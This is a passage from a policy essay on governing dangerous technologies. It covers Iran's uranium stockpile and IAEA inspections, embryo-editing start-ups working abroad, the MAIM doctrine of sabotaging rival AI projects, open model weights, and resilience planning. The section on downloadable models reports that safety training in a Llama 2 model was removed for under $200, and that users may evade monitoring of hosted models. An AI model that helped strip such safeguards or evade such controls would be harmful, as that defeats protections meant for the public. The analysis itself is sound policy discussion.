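Iran may have had such a plant. On 12 June 2025, it told the IAEA about a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that they have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly warns that failing to verify the uranium does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

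In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says it will not admit them to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met. It also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Both campaigns followed IAEA findings against Iran, so other governments may worry that cooperating with inspectors will help an enemy justify an attack. That could make inspections harder in countries outside the dispute.

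### Whether attacks delay weapons programmes or drive them

Supporters of force point out that Iraq still had no nuclear bomb ten years after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor. Israel also destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer came to a different conclusion about Iraq in a 2011 article based partly on Iraqi sources. She argued that before the raid, Iraq's weapons effort was unfocused and Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed his account of his own role, so his numbers may be unreliable, but inspectors found a large enrichment programme in 1991.

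Both sides can be right, because an attack may delay a bomb and also make a government more determined to build one. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of trying to build a bomb, which would take two years. After an attack, the chance that it tries rises to 60%, but building the bomb would now take six years. The attack looks like a success three years later, when the chance that the government has a bomb is zero instead of 30%, but a failure after seven years, when the chance is 60% instead of 30%.

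Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on how the attacker uses the time it gains. Iraq's secret programme ended because of another war and the inspections that followed. Seventeen months after the first strikes on Iran, there was neither an agreement nor regular inspection, so nothing had yet made the delay permanent.

### Companies that want to edit embryos abroad

A company can avoid its home country's rules by doing the forbidden work abroad. Three American start-ups disclosed plans in 2025 to develop heritable genome editing. Preventive, the San Francisco company that has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bootstrap Bio reportedly planned to work in Honduras. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, said it would begin with animals. None has announced a pregnancy. All three say they want to prevent disease,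 although Bootstrap Bio's founders have also talked about enhancing healthy children.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other industry and scientific groups called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They argued that the technique is unsafe and that couples usually have other ways to avoid passing on a disease, such as testing embryos. A moratorium would make it harder for a company to recruit respected scientists, but it would carry no penalties. The 1974 moratorium on gene splicing worked partly because public agencies could withhold money, but the companies pursuing heritable editing have private investors.

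The doctor John Zhang and his team replaced the faulty mitochondrial DNA in a patient's egg in New York, a procedure that US regulators could not approve, then transferred the embryo to her in Mexico. A boy was born in April 2016. The next year the Food and Drug Administration told Zhang to stop marketing the technique and warned that exporting such embryos was also illegal. The agency had some power over him because he did part of the work in New York, but it would have had much less if he had done everything in Mexico.

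Countries differ in how far their laws apply to citizens outside their borders. Chinese criminal law generally covers crimes that Chinese citizens commit abroad, so China could prosecute one who implanted an edited embryo in another country, though prosecutors may drop cases with a maximum sentence of three years or less. France treats cloning babies as a serious crime and can prosecute a French citizen who does it in any country. Britain's fertility law mainly covers work done in Britain. In the United States, the annual budget restriction stops regulators from considering a clinical trial, but it does not bar an American company from running one overseas.

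Congress could change this, since it already punishes Americans for bribing foreign officials. A law on heritable editing should apply to companies, their investors and their doctors, who usually have money or a medical licence to lose at home. It should not penalise the children, who did nothing wrong and may need years of medical care. Penalties for parents could lead families to hide a child's origins from doctors.

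### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no major power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI, because the losers would have to live under the rival's control or suffer the consequences if it lost control of its system. A state that sought such dominance would therefore expect others to sabotage its project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other.

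*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses. A rival would begin with spying and covert interference, such as having an employee sabotage a training run. It could then mount cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling, and finally bomb data centres. The paper suggests that governments make the ladder clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities. It presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) largely as a description of how states already behave, since several could carry out such attacks today.

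Detection is the first difficulty. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is training, and a better algorithm leaves no trace outside the computers. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies would raise an alarm in 80% of such cases, but also in 10% of cases where there was no bid. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

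0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

About seven in ten attacks would hit a country that was not making a bid. More openness would reduce these errors, but governments may resist it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that revealing a cyberweapon ruins it, whereas inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful.

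The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about AI that rapidly improves AI with little human help, but companies are likely to automate their research gradually. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the charity 80,000 Hours and favours slowing development, thinks full automation could be possible as soon as 2027. If two governments disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, one may attack while the other still believes it is behaving normally.

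The risk of escalation is the most serious objection to sabotage. Israel attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons, but the likely targets in an AI race are the United States and China, which have thousands between them. Sabotage may also fail, because the owner may keep copies of the weights elsewhere, and a rival that has stolen them would lose nothing if the original data centre were destroyed. Limited cyberattacks on a training run seem a more believable threat than bombing, but they would do less to stop it.

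The threat of sabotage may be most useful as an argument for agreements. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to show its rivals that it is not seeking dominance, and inspections would reduce false alarms. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, whether or not the threat deters anyone.

### Models that anyone can download

Once people have copied a published AI model, no export ban, court order or air strike can undo its release, so controls on the weights have to work before publication. The November rule also abolished an American export control on model weights, but that control had never applied to published weights.

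Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are released, because people who have the weights can change them. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals that Meta had trained into one of its Llama 2 models. A company that offers its model only over the internet can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, although users may try to evade these controls.

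Publishing a model lets small companies and poorer countries use it without depending on a foreign supplier, and lets outside researchers examine it for faults. These benefits may well outweigh the risks for most models. The case for publishing is weaker when a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because a single user could do enormous damage.

A ban in one country would not solve the problem, since developers in several countries publish capable models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap remains similar, a dangerous capability found in a closed model would reach downloadable models about three months later. Regulators could use that time by requiring a developer that finds such a capability to warn those who will have to defend against it, such as software makers or public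 health agencies.

### Planning for when enforcement fails

American nuclear operators and local authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people within about ten miles of a plant if there is an accident, and they test their plans in a full exercise every two years. Planners also have to consider the danger of the response itself. The Fukushima evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people moved from hospitals and care homes. Sheltering some of these people for longer would probably have been safer.

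Detecting an engineered pathogen early can matter more than knowing who made it. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier means responding to one-eighth as many cases. Testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic sequences could provide that warning, and stocks of good masks would protect essential workers while scientists developed a vaccine. These defences also work against natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes.

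For AI, the equivalents include fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them and making sure that hospitals and power companies can work without their usual computers. The weak point is how quickly defenders can act. If criminals can download a model that is skilled at hacking three months after a comparable closed model appears, a hospital that takes six months from the closed model's release to install repairs will be exposed for three months.

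Wiblin expects another serious AI incident to make Congress far more willing to act and argues that people should draft careful legislation now. He also warns that angry legislators who know little about AI may just want to punish the industry. A bill drafted in advance would help guard against both delay and haste, though the next incident may not be the kind it was written for.

### Whether resilience excuses recklessness

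OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have made resilience part of their case for releasing AI widely, meaning society's ability to anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. The Los Angeles Times, in its account of California's lawsuit against the company, reported that they compare resilience to the roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for general use.

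Resilience can give a developer an incentive to take more risks, because everyone else pays to prepare for them. Altman and Pachocki did not argue that public defences make a company's own safeguards unnecessary, and OpenAI promised stronger safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, but the incentive remains. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Better defences that halve the damage reduce the expected harm to $500 million. If the developer then saves time by skipping enough testing to double the chance of an accident, the expected harm is $1 billion again, even though the public has paid for the defences.

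Economists have had a similar argument about cars. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers in safer cars took more risks, and that extra deaths among pedestrians cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies mostly found that seat belts saved many lives and changed driving very little. That is encouraging, but AI developers may have less reason to be careful than drivers, who can die in a crash, because a developer may lose only money.

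The history of seat belts also supports a stricter reading of Altman and Pachocki's comparison. Federal rules required American carmakers to fit seat belts from 1968, and to meet standards for brakes and steering as well. A regulator could likewise charge AI developers part of the cost of public defences, and refuse to accept those defences as a reason for weaker containment or less testing.
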